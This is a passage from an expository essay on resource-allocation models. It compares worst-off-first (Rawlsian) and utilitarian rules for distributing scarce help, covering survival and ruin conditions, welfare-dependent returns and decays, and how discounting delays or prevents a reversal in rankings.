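where ζ is the Greek letter zeta and Σ means the sum over all N people. The planner's choices do not appear in the formula. If the planner has M units of help per period and can give each person at most one, M replaces the 1 in the numerator.

For example, suppose two people each have a decay of 1, but the first has a return of 3 and the second a return of 1. The first needs a quarter of the planner's time and the second needs half, which leaves a quarter over. So ζ is the leftover quarter divided by their total need of 3/4, or 1/3. The weights are 1/3 for the first person and 2/3 for the second. The weighted average rises by (1/3 × 3) − (2/3 × 1) = 1/3 if the first person gets help, and by −(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1) = 1/3 if the second does.

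### When everyone can survive

In Radner's terms, the process survives if the lowest level stays above zero forever, where zero is the minimum the planner considers acceptable. No rule can guarantee survival against every run of bad luck, so the question is whether a rule gives survival a positive probability.

If ζ is zero or negative, no rule can keep everyone above zero forever. The planner cannot give the weighted average an upward trend, and without one, random fluctuations will eventually take the average below zero. At least one person must then be below zero too.

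If ζ is positive, the worst-off-first rule gives a positive chance that everyone survives, provided that everyone starts above zero and a person without help has some chance of getting through a period without a loss. The rule helps the person at the bottom until someone else is lower, so the gaps between people fluctuate within a stable range instead of widening without limit. Everyone's welfare must then grow at the same long-run rate, which is ζ because the weighted average grows at ζ. Therefore, if any rule gives a chance that everyone survives, the worst-off-first rule does too, and this happens exactly when ζ > 0.

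For a single activity with an upward trend, Radner shows that the chance of ever reaching zero falls exponentially as the starting level rises. An activity that has survived for a long time has probably reached a high level and is likely to go on surviving, so most of the danger comes early. Seshadri and Shapira use a weaker standard, which they call stability. It allows levels to fall below zero, provided the manager can always bring them back up within a limited expected time.

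Radner and Rothschild also studied a rule of constant proportions, which gives each activity a fixed share of attention whatever its current level. With suitable shares, this rule also lifts everyone and allows survival. In the two-person example, the first person needs a third of the help and the second needs two-thirds, and each then gains 1/3 per period. Under an equal split, the second person's welfare would have no upward trend and would be certain to reach zero eventually. The planner has to know the returns and decays to set the right shares in advance, whereas the worst-off-first rule produces those shares automatically.

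The survival result also does not show that worst-off-first gives the best chance of survival, but Grandits and Klein (2020), in *Ruin probability in a two-dimensional model with correlated Brownian motions*, proved that it does in a continuous-time version. Their model has two insurance companies with equally volatile finances that can transfer money to each other. Always giving as much support as possible to the poorer company maximises the chance that neither ever goes bankrupt, even if the same shocks tend to hit both.

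The proof uses the fact that both companies are solvent exactly as long as the gap between their funds is smaller than their combined funds. Transfers do not affect the combined funds, so they can help only by narrowing the gap, and supporting the poorer company narrows it fastest.

McKean and Shepp (2005), in *The Advantage of Capitalism vs. Socialism Depends on the Criterion*, had already studied a case with independent shocks, in which the supported company has an upward trend of 1 and the other has no trend. If the companies start at x and y, with x the smaller, the best achievable chance that both survive is

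1 − e^(−2x) − 2x e^(−(x + y)).

If two companies both start at 2, they have a 91% chance, compared with 83% if they start at 1 and 3. The combined funds are 4 in both cases, but the poorer company is closer to bankruptcy in the second.

### What happens when help goes to the best-off

Under the best-off-first rule, the leader's welfare rises on average while everyone else's falls, so the gap tends to grow. A bad run can still let someone else overtake, but Wu and colleagues show that after each change of leader, the chance that the leader never changes again is at least some fixed positive number. The chance of many changes therefore shrinks towards zero, and eventually one person receives all the help from then on. Who that is depends on the starting levels and on luck.

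That person's welfare then grows at fᵢ, while every other person's falls without limit at their own decay rate. So with two or more people, the chance that everyone survives is zero under the best-off-first rule, however large ζ is.

### Why identical people give a tie

Now suppose that everyone has the same return f and the same decay g. Whoever gets the help, one person gains f and N − 1 people lose g, so the expected total changes by

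f − (N − 1)g

per period. Every rule that uses all the help therefore has the same expected total at every horizon. The cumulative and discounted totals tie as well, so these rules have no crossing time.

With ten people, a return of 12 and a decay of 1, the total grows by 12 − 9 = 3 per period. Each person needs 1/13 of the planner's time to stay steady, which leaves 3/13 to spare, and ζ is 3/13 divided by 10/13, or 0.3. The planner could divide the same help in very different ways:

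| How the planner divides the help | Average change per person per period | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off-first | 0.3 for all ten | 3 |
| Hold nine people steady and give the rest to the tenth | 0 for nine, 3 for one | 3 |
| Best-off-first, once one person gets all the help | −1 for nine, 12 for one | 3 |

After 1,000 periods at these rates, each person has gained 300 under worst-off-first. Under best-off-first, one person has gained 12,000 and each of the others has lost 1,000. A utilitarian is indifferent, and anyone who gives even slightly more weight to the worse-off prefers worst-off-first. This assumes that the numbers measure welfare. If they measured income, and an extra dollar did more for a poor person than for a rich one, a utilitarian would also prefer worst-off-first.

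The middle row comes from Seshadri and Shapira's problem, in which a manager has to keep routine tasks under control while making progress on one long-term project. They show that the manager can raise the level of the routine tasks very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time. This takes a negligible share of the manager's attention in the long run and gives those tasks a chance of never reaching zero.

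The tie also depends on the planner being able to switch from one person to another without loss. Once the ten people have similar levels, worst-off-first switches in nearly every period, because 12 units of help take the lowest person well above the rest. If every switch wasted 4 units, the total would fall by about 1 per period instead of growing by 3. Helping each person for ten periods in a row would reduce the waste to 0.4 per period and leave growth of 2.6. According to Seshadri and Shapira, a 1975 follow-up paper by Rothschild similarly concluded that when switching causes losses, putting out fires may not be enough for survival, and the manager has to work on each activity for longer at a time.

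### When there is too little help for everyone

If the return is 8 instead of 12, the total falls by 1 per period under every rule, and ζ is −0.1. Suppose all ten people start with a welfare of 100. Under worst-off-first, they decline together and reach zero after about 1,000 periods. Under best-off-first, nine of them reach zero after about 100 periods, but the tenth's welfare keeps rising.

Between periods 100 and 1,000, worst-off-first therefore has ten people above zero, while the other policy has one. After that, worst-off-first has none and the other policy still has one. The ranking by number of people above zero changes with the horizon, even though the expected totals are always equal.

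The planner could do better than either rule at keeping people above zero in the long run by abandoning two people and applying worst-off-first to the other eight. The total for those eight grows by 8 − 7 = 1 per period, so each gains 0.125 on average and has a chance of surviving. The two abandoned people lose 1 each, so the overall total still falls by 1 per period.

The best allocation can thus depend on whether the planner wants everyone to survive or as many people as possible. McKean and Shepp asked whether a government should give tax breaks to the richer or the weaker of two companies. They found, as De Bruyne, Randon-Furling and Redner (2021) explain in *A Tale of Two (and More) Altruists*, that the allocation that maximises the chance that both companies stay solvent differs from the one that maximises the expected number that do. In *Optimal Surviving Strategy for Drifted Brownian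 Motions with Absorption*, Tang and Tsai (2015) proved for one model where reaching zero is final that helping the weakest of those who remain can also save the most people when the group is very large.

### When people differ but their rates stay fixed

If people have different returns and decays, the total does depend on who gets the help. In the earlier two-person example, helping the first person changes the total by 3 − 1 = 2, and helping the second changes it by 1 − 1 = 0. Largest-gain-first always helps the first person, so the total grows by 2 per period while the second person's welfare falls without limit. Worst-off-first raises each person's welfare by an average of 1/3 per period, so the total grows by only 2/3. Protecting the worst-off person therefore reduces the growth in total welfare by 4/3 per period.

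A longer horizon does not turn that loss into a gain. The expected change in the total is fᵢ + gᵢ for the person helped, minus the sum of everyone's decays. With fixed rates, today's choice does not affect what help can achieve tomorrow, so a planner who takes the largest gain in every period also gets the largest expected total at every horizon. The same would be true if the gains changed from year to year for reasons unrelated to the planner's choices.

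Worst-off-first can still overtake best-off-first, because a planner who always helps the leader pays no attention to how much the help achieves. Suppose three people start at 0, 40 and 40, have returns of 3, 4 and 19, and all have a decay of 1. Ignore chance, and let ties go to the person listed first. Best-off-first then helps the second person in every period. Worst-off-first helps the first person for ten periods, until all three are at 30, and after that divides its help among them. The totals are as follows:

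| Periods elapsed | Worst-off-first | Best-off-first | Largest-gain-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 250 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 420 |
| 30 | 150 | 140 | 590 |

Worst-off-first overtakes best-off-first here because it gives some of the help to the third person, who gains the most from it. But largest-gain-first gives the third person all the help, so it is far ahead of both throughout.

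Worst-off-first can overtake largest-gain-first in the expected total only if helping someone now changes how much people later gain from help or lose without it. In this model, that requires returns or decays that depend on a person's current welfare. Returns that vary with welfare are not enough on their own to make the two policies' long-run growth differ. Wu and colleagues find that the policies tie in average long-run growth when decay is constant, everyone's returns have the same upper and lower limits, and the survival condition holds, whether returns rise or fall with welfare.

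## When the worst-off-first rule gains the larger total, and when it loses

The rules no longer tie when decay depends on welfare. Wu and colleagues prove that if people lose more the worse off they are, worst-off-first eventually produces higher average growth than the utilitarian rules, provided there is enough help to lift everyone. If there is far too little help, the utilitarian rules produce higher average growth.

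### How returns and decays change with welfare

In Wu and colleagues' main model, as welfare rises from very low to very high, a person's return f rises from f⁻ to f⁺ and the decay g falls from g⁺ to g⁻. For example, someone with savings may be able to finish a training course that someone in debt has to abandon, and may also lose less after a spell of illness. They call this pattern a Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's name for advantages that lead to further advantages.

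The rates may change at different welfare levels for different people, but the four limits are the same for everyone. In each period the planner has M units of help for N people and gives nobody more than one. The survival condition is now

M f⁻ > (N − M) g⁺.

This means that the help adds more than all the people without help lose, even if everyone is so badly off that help achieves its least and neglect costs its most. The ruin condition is

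M f⁺ < (N − M) g⁻.

In this case the help adds less than the others lose, even if everyone is so well off that help has its greatest effect and neglect does the least harm. In the earlier formula, ζ is positive under survival even at the least favourable rates, and negative under ruin even at the most favourable rates.

Wu and colleagues compare two Rawlsian rules with three utilitarian ones. The Rawlsian rules are worst-off-first and a rule that helps whoever would lose most without help, usually the same person because decay falls with welfare. The utilitarian rules are best-off-first, largest-gain-first, and a rule that helps whoever has the highest return, ignoring any loss the help prevents. The long-run results are the same within each group, though the proof for largest-gain-first also requires f + g, the full difference that help makes, to rise with welfare.

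### Growth under survival and under ruin

Under the survival condition, average growth per person approaches

(M/N) f⁺ − ((N − M)/N) g⁻ with worst-off-first, and

(M/N) f⁺ − ((N − M)/N) g⁺ with the utilitarian rules.

Worst-off-first is ahead by ((N − M)/N)(g⁺ − g⁻). Under the ruin condition, the utilitarian formula stays the same, but growth with worst-off-first becomes

(M/N) f⁻ − ((N − M)/N) g⁺,

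and the utilitarian rules are ahead by (M/N)(f⁺ − f⁻). These rates hold with probability one. Luck can decide who gets the help under the utilitarian rules, but it doesn't change the average growth rate.

Suppose there are ten people and one unit of help, and decay falls from 1 for the very badly off to 0.5 for the very well off. If returns rise from 12 to 20, the survival condition holds because 12 is more than 9 × 1. If they rise only from 2 to 4, the ruin condition holds because 4 is less than 9 × 0.5. The long-run growth rates are as follows:

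| Returns | Condition | Worst-off-first | Utilitarian rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 20 | survival | 1.55 for all ten | 20 for one and −1 for nine (average 1.10) |
| 2 to 4 | ruin | −0.70 for all ten | 4 for one and −1 for nine (average −0.50) |

Over 1,000 periods at the survival rates, the total rises by 15,500 under worst-off-first and by 11,000 under the utilitarian rules. At the ruin rates, it falls by 7,000 and 5,000 respectively.

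Under survival, the person who gets the help ends up well off whichever rule the planner follows, so the help always adds 20. The totals differ because the other nine are also well off under worst-off-first and lose 0.5 each, but are very badly off under the utilitarian rules and lose 1 each. Under ruin, the people without help end up losing 1 each whichever rule the planner follows, and the totals differ because of who gets the help. Worst-off-first gives it to someone very badly off, where it adds 2, while the utilitarian rules give it to someone very well off, where it adds 4.

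The lowest welfare level does better in the long run under worst-off-first, whichever condition holds. Under survival it rises by 1.55 per period instead of falling by 1, and under ruin it falls by 0.7 per period instead of 1. So a Rawlsian and a utilitarian who both judge these rules by long-run growth agree on worst-off-first under survival and disagree under ruin.

Under survival, worst-off-first also achieves the highest long-run growth that any rule can. In a single period, the help can add at most M f⁺ to the total, and the people without it must lose at least (N − M) g⁻. Worst-off-first eventually reaches both limits. A far-sighted utilitarian might still have a larger total at a given horizon, perhaps by getting people into the favourable range sooner, but the difference becomes negligible relative to the time elapsed.

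Under ruin, a planner can do better than the utilitarian rules. Suppose that returns rise from 2 to 4 and all ten people start very well off. As with fixed rates, the planner could abandon two people and apply worst-off-first to the other eight. While those eight remain well off, their total grows by 4 − 7 × 0.5 = 0.5 per period, which gives them a chance of staying well off for good. The two abandoned people eventually lose 1 each. The average change is (0.5 − 2)/10 = −0.15 per person, compared with −0.5 under the utilitarian rules.

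### Why everyone rises together, or most people fall

The proof for worst-off-first under survival has three steps, which we can follow with returns from 12 to 20:

1. Whoever gets the help, average welfare rises by at least (M f⁻ − (N − M) g⁺)/N per period in expectation. Here that is (12 − 9)/10 = 0.3.
2. As with fixed rates, the gaps between people become negligible relative to the time elapsed. The lowest level therefore rises along with the average and eventually passes any level we choose.
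3. By then, everyone is so well off that the return is close to 20 and the decay is close to 0.5. Growth per person therefore approaches (20 − 9 × 0.5)/10 = 1.55.

Wu and colleagues adapt the second step from Rothschild's 1975 follow-up to the original model. Under ruin, a similar argument works in the opposite direction. The average falls whatever the planner does, the gaps again stay small, and everyone sinks to the range where returns are lowest and decays are highest.

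Under the utilitarian rules, the same M people eventually receive all the help, just as one person does under best-off-first with fixed rates. To limit the chance that a run of bad luck makes the planner switch to someone else, Wu and colleagues use Lundberg's inequality, which actuaries use to estimate an insurer's risk of bankruptcy. Let Z be the change in a helped person's welfare in one period, and let r be the positive number for which the expected value of e^(−rZ) is 1. The chance that this person's welfare ever falls to u units below its present level is then at most

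e^(−ru).

For example, suppose each period a helped person's welfare rises by 1 with probability 3/4 and falls by 1 with probability 1/4. Then e^r is 3, because (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(3) = 1. The bound is therefore 1/3ᵘ, so the chance of ever losing four units is at most 1 in 81.

In the model, the distribution of Z changes with a person's welfare, so there may be no single r that makes the expected value exactly 1 at every level. Wu and colleagues prove that some positive r always keeps it at or below 1, which is enough for the bound. The same inequality, applied in the opposite direction, limits the chance that someone without help ever climbs back. Together, these bounds explain why each switch has at least some fixed chance p of being the last. The chance of more than m switches is therefore at most about (1 − p)ᵐ. Even if p is only 0.1, the chance of more than 50 switches is at most about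 half a percent.

Largest-gain-first needs the extra assumption about f + g because it compares the effects of help rather than people's welfare levels. If f + g rises with welfare, helping someone increases the effect of helping them again, and neglect reduces it. If f + g fell as welfare rose, the planner would turn to neglected people as their welfare declined.

These results don't require the planner to give all the help to one person at a time. Wu and colleagues also study rules that divide one unit of help among everyone in each period. One rule makes each person's share proportional to e^U, where U is their current welfare, so someone one unit better off gets about 2.7 times as much. If everyone has the same return and decay functions, one person still ends up with practically all the help, and average growth is the same as under best-off-first. If the shares are proportional to e^(−U)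 instead, growth under survival is the same as under worst-off-first.

### Between survival and ruin

If returns rise from 2 to 12 and decays are as before, neither condition holds. The return of 2 is too low for survival, which requires more than 9, and the return of 12 is too high for ruin, which requires less than 4.5. Wu and colleagues leave the comparison open in cases like this, but their formula for the utilitarian rules needs neither condition, so it still gives average growth of (12 − 9)/10 = 0.3 under those rules.

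Under worst-off-first, the change in total welfare depends heavily on how well off people are at the start. If everyone is very well off, the total changes by 12 − 9 × 0.5 = 7.5 per period, or 0.75 per person. If everyone is very badly off, it changes by 2 − 9 × 1 = −7, or −0.7 per person. If the return and the decay both change linearly as welfare goes from 0 to 100, the total holds steady when all ten people are at about 48. If they start well above that level, their welfare will probably keep rising, and worst-off-first will beat the utilitarian rules, with a change of 0.75 per person per period against 0.3. If they start well below it, their welfare will probably keep falling, and worst-off-first will lose, with −0.7 against 0.3.

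Near the tipping level, chance can make the group rise or fall. If q is the probability that it rises for good, expected long-run growth per person under worst-off-first is 0.75q − 0.7(1 − q). This exceeds 0.3 only if q is above about 69%, so a utilitarian planner would prefer worst-off-first only above that probability.

When everyone starts at the bottom, a far-sighted planner could do better than either rule. The planner could help one person until they are very well off and then turn to a second, because the first now loses only 0.5 per period and can manage for a long time without help. The two can then build up enough welfare to get by while the planner helps a third, and so on. Once all ten are well off, worst-off-first keeps them growing at 0.75 each. Neither rule gets there from the bottom, because largest-gain-first never moves on from the first person and worst-off-first spreads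 the help too thinly at the start. But under the planner's approach, the people helped last lose 1 per period while they wait, and may be much worse off by the time their turn comes.

### Other patterns of returns and decays

The theorems assume that returns rise with welfare and decays fall, but either could follow another pattern. Wu and colleagues simulated all nine combinations of rising, falling and constant rates, always with the survival condition in force and the same limits for everyone. The table gives the rules with the higher long-run average growth:

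| | Returns fall with welfare | Returns rise with welfare | Returns constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay falls with welfare | Rawlsian rules and some utilitarian rules | Rawlsian rules | Rawlsian rules and some utilitarian rules |
| Decay rises with welfare | Some utilitarian rules | Utilitarian rules | Utilitarian rules |
| Decay constant | Tie | Tie | Tie |

The pattern of decay determines whether the Rawlsian rules do well. Under survival, anyone who keeps getting help eventually becomes well off, so the eventual return is the same whichever rule the planner follows, but the losses among people without help differ. If decay rises with welfare, those people lose less when they are badly off than when they are well off, so lifting everyone increases the losses. For example, someone with a large house may have more to lose in a bad year than someone who rents a room.

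The results are mixed largely because a utilitarian rule can pick the same people as worst-off-first. When decay slows as welfare rises and returns are constant, help makes the largest difference to the worst-off person. Largest-gain-first then matches worst-off-first, while best-off-first still lets most people's welfare decline. A utilitarian planner who counts the losses prevented by help may therefore already be following the Rawlsian rule.

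Wu and colleagues prove a weaker result for diminishing returns, where f and f + g fall with welfare above some level, so help can make the most difference to people in the middle. In 2020, for example, Austria introduced an algorithm that predicted unemployed people's chances of finding work, and offered most support to those with intermediate chances. Wu and colleagues assume that everyone has the same return and decay functions, and that help makes less difference to the very badly off than to the very well off. They prove only that worst-off-first then has the higher growth with some positive probability.

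The result is weaker because largest-gain-first can now lift everyone too. Above the peak, it favours the less well off, just as worst-off-first does, so the two tie if everyone gets past the peak and stays there. But someone who falls far enough below the peak will never again be the person who would gain most from help. Suppose returns settle at 20 for the very well off, decays run from 1 to 0.5, and only six of the ten people get past the peak. Average growth is then (20 − 5 × 0.5 − 4 × 1)/10 = 1.35, compared with 1.10 under best-off-first and 1.55 under worst-off-first.

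### When some people gain more from help than others

The comparison also depends on everyone having the same limits. Suppose two people have constant returns of 3 and 2, and for both, decay falls from 1 to 0.2 as welfare rises. Worst-off-first raises each person's welfare by about 1.10 per period in the long run, so the total grows by 2.21. Largest-gain-first always helps the first person, who gains 3 per period while the other loses 1, so the total grows by 2, which is less than under worst-off-first.

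Now suppose the second person's return is only 1. Largest-gain-first still gives growth of 2. Worst-off-first must now give the second person about three-quarters of the help to keep the two level, and the total grows by only 1.35. The survival condition holds in both versions, so meeting it does not guarantee that worst-off-first gains the larger total. The planner has to weigh the benefit of keeping the second person out of the range where decay is high against the growth lost by giving help to someone who gains much less from it.

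Wu and colleagues explored this question by simulation. They drew each person's limits from normal distributions, varying how much people differed and how much faster the badly off declined than the well off. For each setting, they generated 50 sets of limits and ran the model 50 times on each set. Over a range of settings where people differed moderately, worst-off-first tended to have a smaller total than best-off-first after 10 periods and a larger one after 6,000. It did better when the badly off declined much faster than the well off.

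These settings compare worst-off-first with best-off-first, which ignores people's returns. When people differ, largest-gain-first is harder to beat because it favours those with high returns. The results show that worst-off-first can still gain the larger total when there are some differences between people, but they don't establish how large those differences can be before it loses to a planner who knows who gains most.

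### Random help achieves the same growth

Wu and colleagues also consider a planner who helps M people chosen at random in each period. Under survival, and with the same limits for everyone, this leads to the same long-run growth as worst-off-first. In the example with returns from 12 to 20, each person gets help in a tenth of all periods. Even the very badly off gain at least 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.3 per period on average, so everyone eventually becomes well off. From then on, they gain an average of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.55 per period. A fixed rota that helps each person every tenth period would have the same effect.

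So the higher growth comes from helping everyone often enough that nobody sinks into the range where decay is high, not from giving priority to the worst-off. Anyone who uses these theorems to argue for that priority needs a further reason to prefer it to a lottery or a rota.

There are such reasons, though long-run growth does not reflect them. After 10,000 periods at the later rates, each person has gained 15,500 on average under the lottery, with a standard deviation of about 600 from luck in the draw alone. Worst-off-first keeps people much closer together. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, growth under the random rule also took longer to approach its long-run rate, although this disadvantage disappeared when the planner could help more people at once. If people differ, equal chances may not be enough to lift everyone, as the equal split with fixed rates showed.

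### If welfare has a floor or a ceiling

In the model, a neglected person's welfare falls for ever. Adding a floor can reverse the result under survival. Suppose returns rise from 12 to 20 and nobody's welfare can fall below zero. Under the utilitarian rules, nine people eventually reach zero and stay there, while the tenth gains 20 per period. Average growth is then 2, compared with 1.55 under worst-off-first. In general, with a floor, average growth under the utilitarian rules is (M/N) f⁺, which exceeds growth under worst-off-first by ((N − M)/N) g⁻. This fits the table above, since a floor means that the very badly off lose less than the well off.

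Whether there is a floor depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure wealth, people can't lose much more than they own, except by going into debt. If they measure how good or bad life is, continual decline means nine people suffer more and more without limit. Under survival, the utilitarian rules lose because the model includes every further unit of that suffering.

The model also has no ceiling on welfare. If welfare can't fall below 0 or rise above 1,000, everyone's long-run growth rate is zero, so we have to compare levels instead. Worst-off-first keeps all ten people near 1,000, for a total near 10,000, while best-off-first leaves one person near 1,000 and nine at zero. Largest-gain-first no longer neglects anyone permanently. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, more help only prevents a loss of 0.5, so the planner moves on to others who can gain 12 or more. With both a floor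 and a ceiling, worst-off-first therefore produces a far larger total than best-off-first, but little or no more than largest-gain-first.

### How much help survival requires

We can rewrite the survival condition as f⁻/g⁺ > (N − M)/M. If the planner can help one person in ten, help to the very badly off must add more than nine times what a very badly off person loses in a period without it. If the planner can help one in a hundred, it must add more than 99 times as much, so a year of job training, for example, would have to make up for more than 99 years of decline. Wu and colleagues ran their main simulations with 206 simulated people and one unit of help, so the requirement there is more than 205 times. Many real programmes reach only a small share of the people who need them, and few kinds of help have effects that large.

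A society that starts out well off may not need a condition this strict, as the example between survival and ruin shows, but the theorem requires it to guarantee the result from any starting point. Wu and colleagues suggest that planners use small pilot studies to estimate returns and decays, then check the survival and ruin conditions against those estimates. A pilot, however, measures people near their present levels of welfare. The people f⁻ and g⁺ describe may be much worse off than anyone in the pilot, and they would be the hardest to study and matter most to the result.

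When help is too scarce for everyone, many people think it right to give up on equality. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) builds this view into the objective, which is utilitarian in a crisis and Rawlsian in normal times. In its main example, a planner has one ventilator for two patients, and the ventilator multiplies a patient's chance of survival by a fixed factor. Suppose the chances are 60% and 30% without it, and the factor is 1.5. Giving it to the stronger patient results in chances of 90% and 30%, or 1.2 expected survivors. Giving it to the weaker patient results in 60% and 45%, or 1.05 expected survivors, but a higher minimum. The planner helps the stronger patient in a crisis and the weaker one in normal times.

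This resembles the split between ruin and survival, except that in the ventilator example the planner's values change with the circumstances. In Wu and colleagues' model, the planner can aim at average growth throughout, and only the best way to achieve it changes.

### Short-sighted and far-sighted planners

The utilitarian planner in these theorems is short-sighted. Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, studied a planner who looks ahead, and found that such a planner can favour disadvantaged people even when equality is not part of the planner's objective.

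In their model, society has a limited number of opportunities, such as university places, to offer to each generation. A person with ability a, between 0 and 1, who is offered a place succeeds with probability σa if they come from a disadvantaged family and σa + τ if they come from an advantaged one. Disadvantaged people who succeed become advantaged, and their children usually inherit the new status. The planner wants as many successes as possible over all generations, but gives less weight to later generations.

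Suppose σ is 0.8 and τ is 0.2. A disadvantaged person with ability 0.75 and an advantaged person with ability 0.5 each have a 60% chance of success. A planner who considers only the present generation is indifferent between them. But if the disadvantaged person succeeds, that person's child will probably have the extra 0.2, so a far-sighted planner prefers to give the place to the disadvantaged person, even if that person's chance of success is slightly lower.

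How long this preference lasts depends on the parameters. With these values of σ and τ, if there are places for more than a quarter of the population, a planner who puts any positive weight on the future favours disadvantaged people in every generation, and their number shrinks towards zero. If places are scarcer, the planner may need to be more patient to do this, or may favour them only until their share of the population falls to a certain level. If the advantage τ is large, lasting preference loses too many successes today. The far-sighted planner therefore gives disadvantaged candidates a bonus for the later benefits of their success. This differs from worst-off-first because the bonus may not be enough to win them a place.

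Short-sightedness can also make helping the worst-off a mistake. In *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence*, Niño-Mora and Pellitero García (2026) consider a health service that can contact only some of its patients in each period to help them keep to their treatment. A contacted patient resumes treatment at once but may lapse again later. The service learns whether a patient has lapsed only by contacting them, so until then it relies on estimated probabilities.

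If every patient's adherence counts equally, the largest immediate gain comes from contacting whoever is most likely to have lapsed, so largest-gain-first and worst-off-first pick the same patients. Both rules ignore how long the benefit will last. Suppose two patients are each 50% likely to have lapsed, and each has a 10% chance per period of recovering without contact. The first lapses again with probability 0.4 per period and the second with probability 0.1. If the service makes no further contact, a contact now adds an average of one period of adherence for the first patient and 2.5 for the second.

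Niño-Mora and Pellitero García compared the short-sighted rule with the Whittle index, a priority score that takes later effects into account. In large simulations, the Whittle index was among the best performers, and the short-sighted rule could do substantially worse when the service could contact few patients. In this model, then, a planner who wants the largest total over time should sometimes pass over the patient who is worst off now, for the same reason that Heidari and Kleinberg's planner sometimes passes over the candidate most likely to succeed.

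## How long the ranking takes to change, and how discounting can prevent it

The theorems on long-run growth don't establish how long worst-off-first takes to overtake the utilitarian rules, which could be ten periods or ten thousand. The delay depends on how far it falls behind at first and how quickly it catches up. If the planner gives later periods less weight, worst-off-first may never catch up.

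### Why the better long-run rule can start behind

Take the earlier example of ten people and one unit of help per period, with returns that rise from 12 to 20 and decays that fall from 1 to 0.5. Suppose these changes happen in a straight line as welfare goes from 0 to 100, everyone starts at zero, and the planner can divide the help. Since the ten start level, a worst-off-first planner splits the help equally. Under best-off-first or largest-gain-first, one person, picked by a tie-break, gets all of it. If we ignore chance, total welfare develops as follows:

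| Periods elapsed | Worst-off-first | Utilitarian rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 77 |
| 50 | 207 | 517 |
| 100 | 591 | 1,067 |
| 200 | 2,051 | 2,167 |
| 250 | 2,826 | 2,717 |
| 400 | 5,151 | 4,367 |

Worst-off-first starts behind because its early help goes to people with low returns. The person the utilitarian planner favours passes a welfare of 100 within seven periods, after which help adds 20 per period. Under worst-off-first, the same help adds little more than 12 at first, and nobody reaches 100 until period 133.

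The benefit of lower decay also builds up slowly. After 50 periods of worst-off-first, everyone has a welfare of about 21 and a decay of 0.9 instead of 1, which saves the group less than one unit per period. The saving reaches 4.5 units per period once everyone's welfare has passed 100. Worst-off-first therefore falls further behind for 105 periods, until it trails by 478 units, and takes the lead only in period 226.

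A planner who cares only about the lowest welfare level prefers worst-off-first from the first period, because the worst-off person is already better off under it.

### The simulation on household survey data

Wu and colleagues simulated their rules on a population based on the Survey of Income and Program Participation, in which the US Census Bureau follows households over time. They used income as a stand-in for starting welfare, with $1,000 as one unit, and condensed 39,720 records into 206 simulated individuals. Returns rose and decays fell with welfare, and random noise changed everyone's welfare at each step. The runs lasted 6,000 steps, with one unit of help per step in one version and ten in the other.

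The utilitarian rules led at first, and the Rawlsian rules overtook them after a few hundred steps. With one unit of help, helping everyone once takes 206 steps, so a delay of that length is not surprising.

Converting those steps into years would be a mistake, because the survey supplied only the starting levels, and Wu and colleagues generated the returns and decays themselves. Their plots for one unit of help show average growth of roughly 210 to 260 units per person per step. Only one person in 206 gets help at a time, so if the plots are labelled correctly, each unit of help must add at least 206 × 210, or about 43,000 units, which is $43 million on the survey's scale. The simulation illustrates the theorem at a finite horizon, but it does not forecast outcomes for American households.

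In Wu and colleagues' simulations of people with different limits, worst-off-first tended to trail best-off-first after 10 steps and lead after 6,000. These results provide little information about when the ranking reversed. After 10 steps, at most ten of the 206 people had received any help, so the earlier comparison covers only the very start of the transient.

### Levels and welfare added up over time

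The curves in these simulations show average growth to date, which does not depend on when the growth happened. Suppose one person jumps from 0 to 100 in the first period and stays there, while another stays at 0 for 99 periods and jumps to 100 in the 100th. Both have grown by an average of 1 per period, but the sum of their levels over all periods is 10,000 for the first person and 100 for the second.

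After two curves cross in a plot of final levels, the policy that was behind still trails on accumulated welfare until its later gains offset its earlier shortfall. In the ten-person example, worst-off-first leads on the final level from period 226 but on accumulated welfare only from period 393.

The earlier two-person example makes the difference easy to calculate. Policy R gave the pair a combined 8 for five periods and 14 afterwards, while U gave them 10 throughout. Let us now read these numbers as yearly additions to a stock of welfare. R's stock falls 10 behind in five years and then gains 4 a year, so the levels cross after 7.5 years. To find when accumulated welfare crosses, we add up the gap between the stocks over time. If the additions arrive evenly through the year, the accumulated gap s years after year 5 is

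−25 − 10s + 2s²,

which reaches zero when s is about 6.8. Accumulated welfare therefore crosses after about 11.8 years.

More generally, suppose a policy adds c less per period than its rival for k periods and d more per period afterwards. The levels cross at k(1 + c/d). Accumulated welfare crosses later by a factor of

1 + √(c/(c + d)),

which always lies between 1 and 2. The factor is about 1.58 here. In the ten-person example, where the gains arrive gradually, it is about 1.74.

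When chance affects outcomes, the maximin ranking can depend on whether we compare expected or actual outcomes, and whether we compare them stage by stage or in total. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) considers a task that has to go to one of two agents in each of two stages. Suppose that doing the task costs 1 and that we look at the agent who bears the higher cost. If the agents take turns, each has a total cost of 1. If a coin decides each stage, each agent's expected total is also 1, so the two methods tie on expected totals, but half the time one agent does the task twice. If we instead take the higher actual total in each case and then average, taking turns is better, at 1 against 1.5. The paper also found that a criterion applied separately to the actual outcome of each stage could produce accumulated utilities that were Pareto dominated by those under the other criteria.

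### When discounting prevents the reversal

Suppose each period's welfare counts δ times as much as that of the period before, where δ (delta) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy that loses c per period for k periods and gains d per period for ever after has a discounted loss of

c(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = c(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ)

and a discounted gain of

d(δᵏ + δᵏ⁺¹ + …) = dδᵏ/(1 − δ).

The gain exceeds the loss only if

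δᵏ > c/(c + d).

In the two-person example, c is 2, d is 4 and k is 5, so the ranking changes only if δ⁵ exceeds 1/3, which requires δ to be above about 0.80. Below that, U stays ahead at every horizon, even though R is better by 4 in every period after the fifth.

Above the threshold, discounting delays the crossing. R first leads at T = 8 without discounting, at T = 10 if δ is 0.9, and at T = 18 if δ is 0.81.

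A factor of 0.80 corresponds to a discount rate of about 25% per period, which is very high if a period is a year. But the threshold becomes much stricter as the early losses last longer. With the same c and d, the limits are:

| Periods of early loss (k) | Lowest discount factor at which R can win | Highest discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.803 | 24.6% |
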